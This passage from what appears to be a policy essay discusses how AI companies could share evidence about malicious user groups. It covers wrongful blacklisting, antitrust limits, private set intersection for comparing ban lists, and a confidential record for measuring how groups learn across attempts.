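Sharing can also spread mistakes. CSIS recalls that after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a university student as a suspect, and the claim spread widely. After Tumbler Ridge, people circulated photographs of an uninvolved Ontario woman with the attacker's last name. If one AI company made such an error and five others copied its decision, an innocent person could lose access to every major model without knowing why.

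Scientists would be especially vulnerable. A virologist whose legitimate question triggers one company's classifier can now ask another company. If a shared list prevented that, researchers might avoid sensitive but valuable subjects such as vaccines for dangerous viruses. One flag from a classifier should therefore never be enough to put someone on a list. A person should first review the case and find evidence of intent or repeated deception.

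Competition law is a different kind of obstacle, because competing companies risk breaking it if they coordinate too closely. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, discuss a proposed bill to keep American antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on security risks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

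The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks whether competing companies would need special protection from antitrust law if they agreed to slow the release of new AI for safety. Such an agreement would affect competition far more than a warning about a gang of extortionists. An agreement to refuse the same customers could still raise antitrust problems, especially if a company used it against a legitimate rival. Sharing evidence and letting each company decide whom to ban would be safer. Meserole also asks for guidance on export controls and on when the public could obtain information that companies give to the government voluntarily.

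### Comparing lists without revealing them

A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find out whether they have banned the same group without showing each other their lists. It uses arithmetic that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

Each company turns every identifier on its list, such as a payment card number, into a number h. Company A raises its numbers to a secret power a, and company B raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. Because (h^a)^b = (h^b)^a, an identifier on both lists becomes the same value. The companies learn which entries match but cannot read the rest of each other's lists.

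The method finds only exact matches, so a group that buys a new card and phone for every account would escape it. It can also connect unrelated people who used the same reseller. A match should therefore lead to a review, in which the companies could exchange a little more information if both still had serious concerns. The conversations themselves could stay with the provider unless a court ordered their release or someone's life was in danger.

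Other safeguards are less technical. Entries could expire after a year unless new evidence appeared, users could appeal, and an independent auditor could check a sample of matches for errors. These measures would slow the system and sometimes help guilty people, but companies could still act alone in an emergency.

### Evidence from outside AI companies

A seized laptop can hold records that no AI provider has, including conversations with an open-weight model, failed versions of a program and notes on what the group planned to change. It may also show who used an account. But police usually get the device only after an arrest, and a careful group may have encrypted or deleted the files.

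Court records can connect evidence from several companies. The complaint in the Tumbler Ridge case relies partly on Discord messages, and prosecutors later alleged that the accused had sent money through PayPal for a lighter to ignite an explosive device. But prosecutors need to prove a crime and have little reason to count how many attempts a suspect needed for each task, so a chart of someone's progress would have to come from the underlying files.

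Purchases can show that a group has moved from asking questions to physical work. If it buys different parts after a failed test, it may have learned something from the failure, or its first supplier may have run out. A failed test can also leave evidence, such as wreckage, injuries or complaints from neighbors. Such evidence is of little use unless someone examines it promptly, which the Japanese police failed to do with the samples they collected from Aum's building.

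### A shared record of attempts

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, already includes O'Leary's letter. Such a database can record known incidents, but not the failed attempts that companies keep to themselves.

Measuring learning would require a confidential record of attempts, including failures. Each entry could include a code for the group, the date, the type and difficulty of the task, the model version and the number of tries. It could also include how many people and agents took part, which of the four levels of competence the group reached, and any ban or arrest since its previous attempt. Investigators can link accounts wrongly, so they should record how confident they are that each attempt was made by the group it is listed under.

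The group from the start of this section shows what such a record could add. A research team would first measure how many tries beginners need to complete a comparable task on each model.

| Task | Source of the evidence | Group's tries | Beginners' tries on the same model | Group's tries as a share of beginners' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider A | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | Provider A | 17 | 20 | 85% |
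| 3 | Provider B | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| 4 | Provider B | 8 | 16 | 50% |
| 5 | Seized laptop | 10 | 20 | 50% |

Provider B's model is better than provider A's, which explains part of the fall from 20 tries to 8. The group also improved, going from needing as many tries as a beginner to needing half as many. Its results on the last task are worse only because the open-weight model is weaker, and it kept its advantage over beginners after losing access to both providers.

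Few groups will leave records of five comparable attempts, but researchers could combine shorter sequences from many groups. Among 60 groups with three attempts each, about 10 would improve steadily by chance. If 25 did, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, even though no group's three attempts would prove anything alone.

If researchers recorded every group from its first known attempt, they could partly correct for groups that give up, but they could not count groups that nobody had found.

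The record would be dangerous if it explained how groups had overcome their problems, so it should describe tasks only in broad categories. It should also leave out names and conversations. An independent body could hold the data, let approved researchers run calculations on it, and release only the totals. Companies would be more willing to contribute failed attempts if regulators could not use the entries to punish them. Victims should still be able to sue over serious harm, using evidence from the companies' own files.
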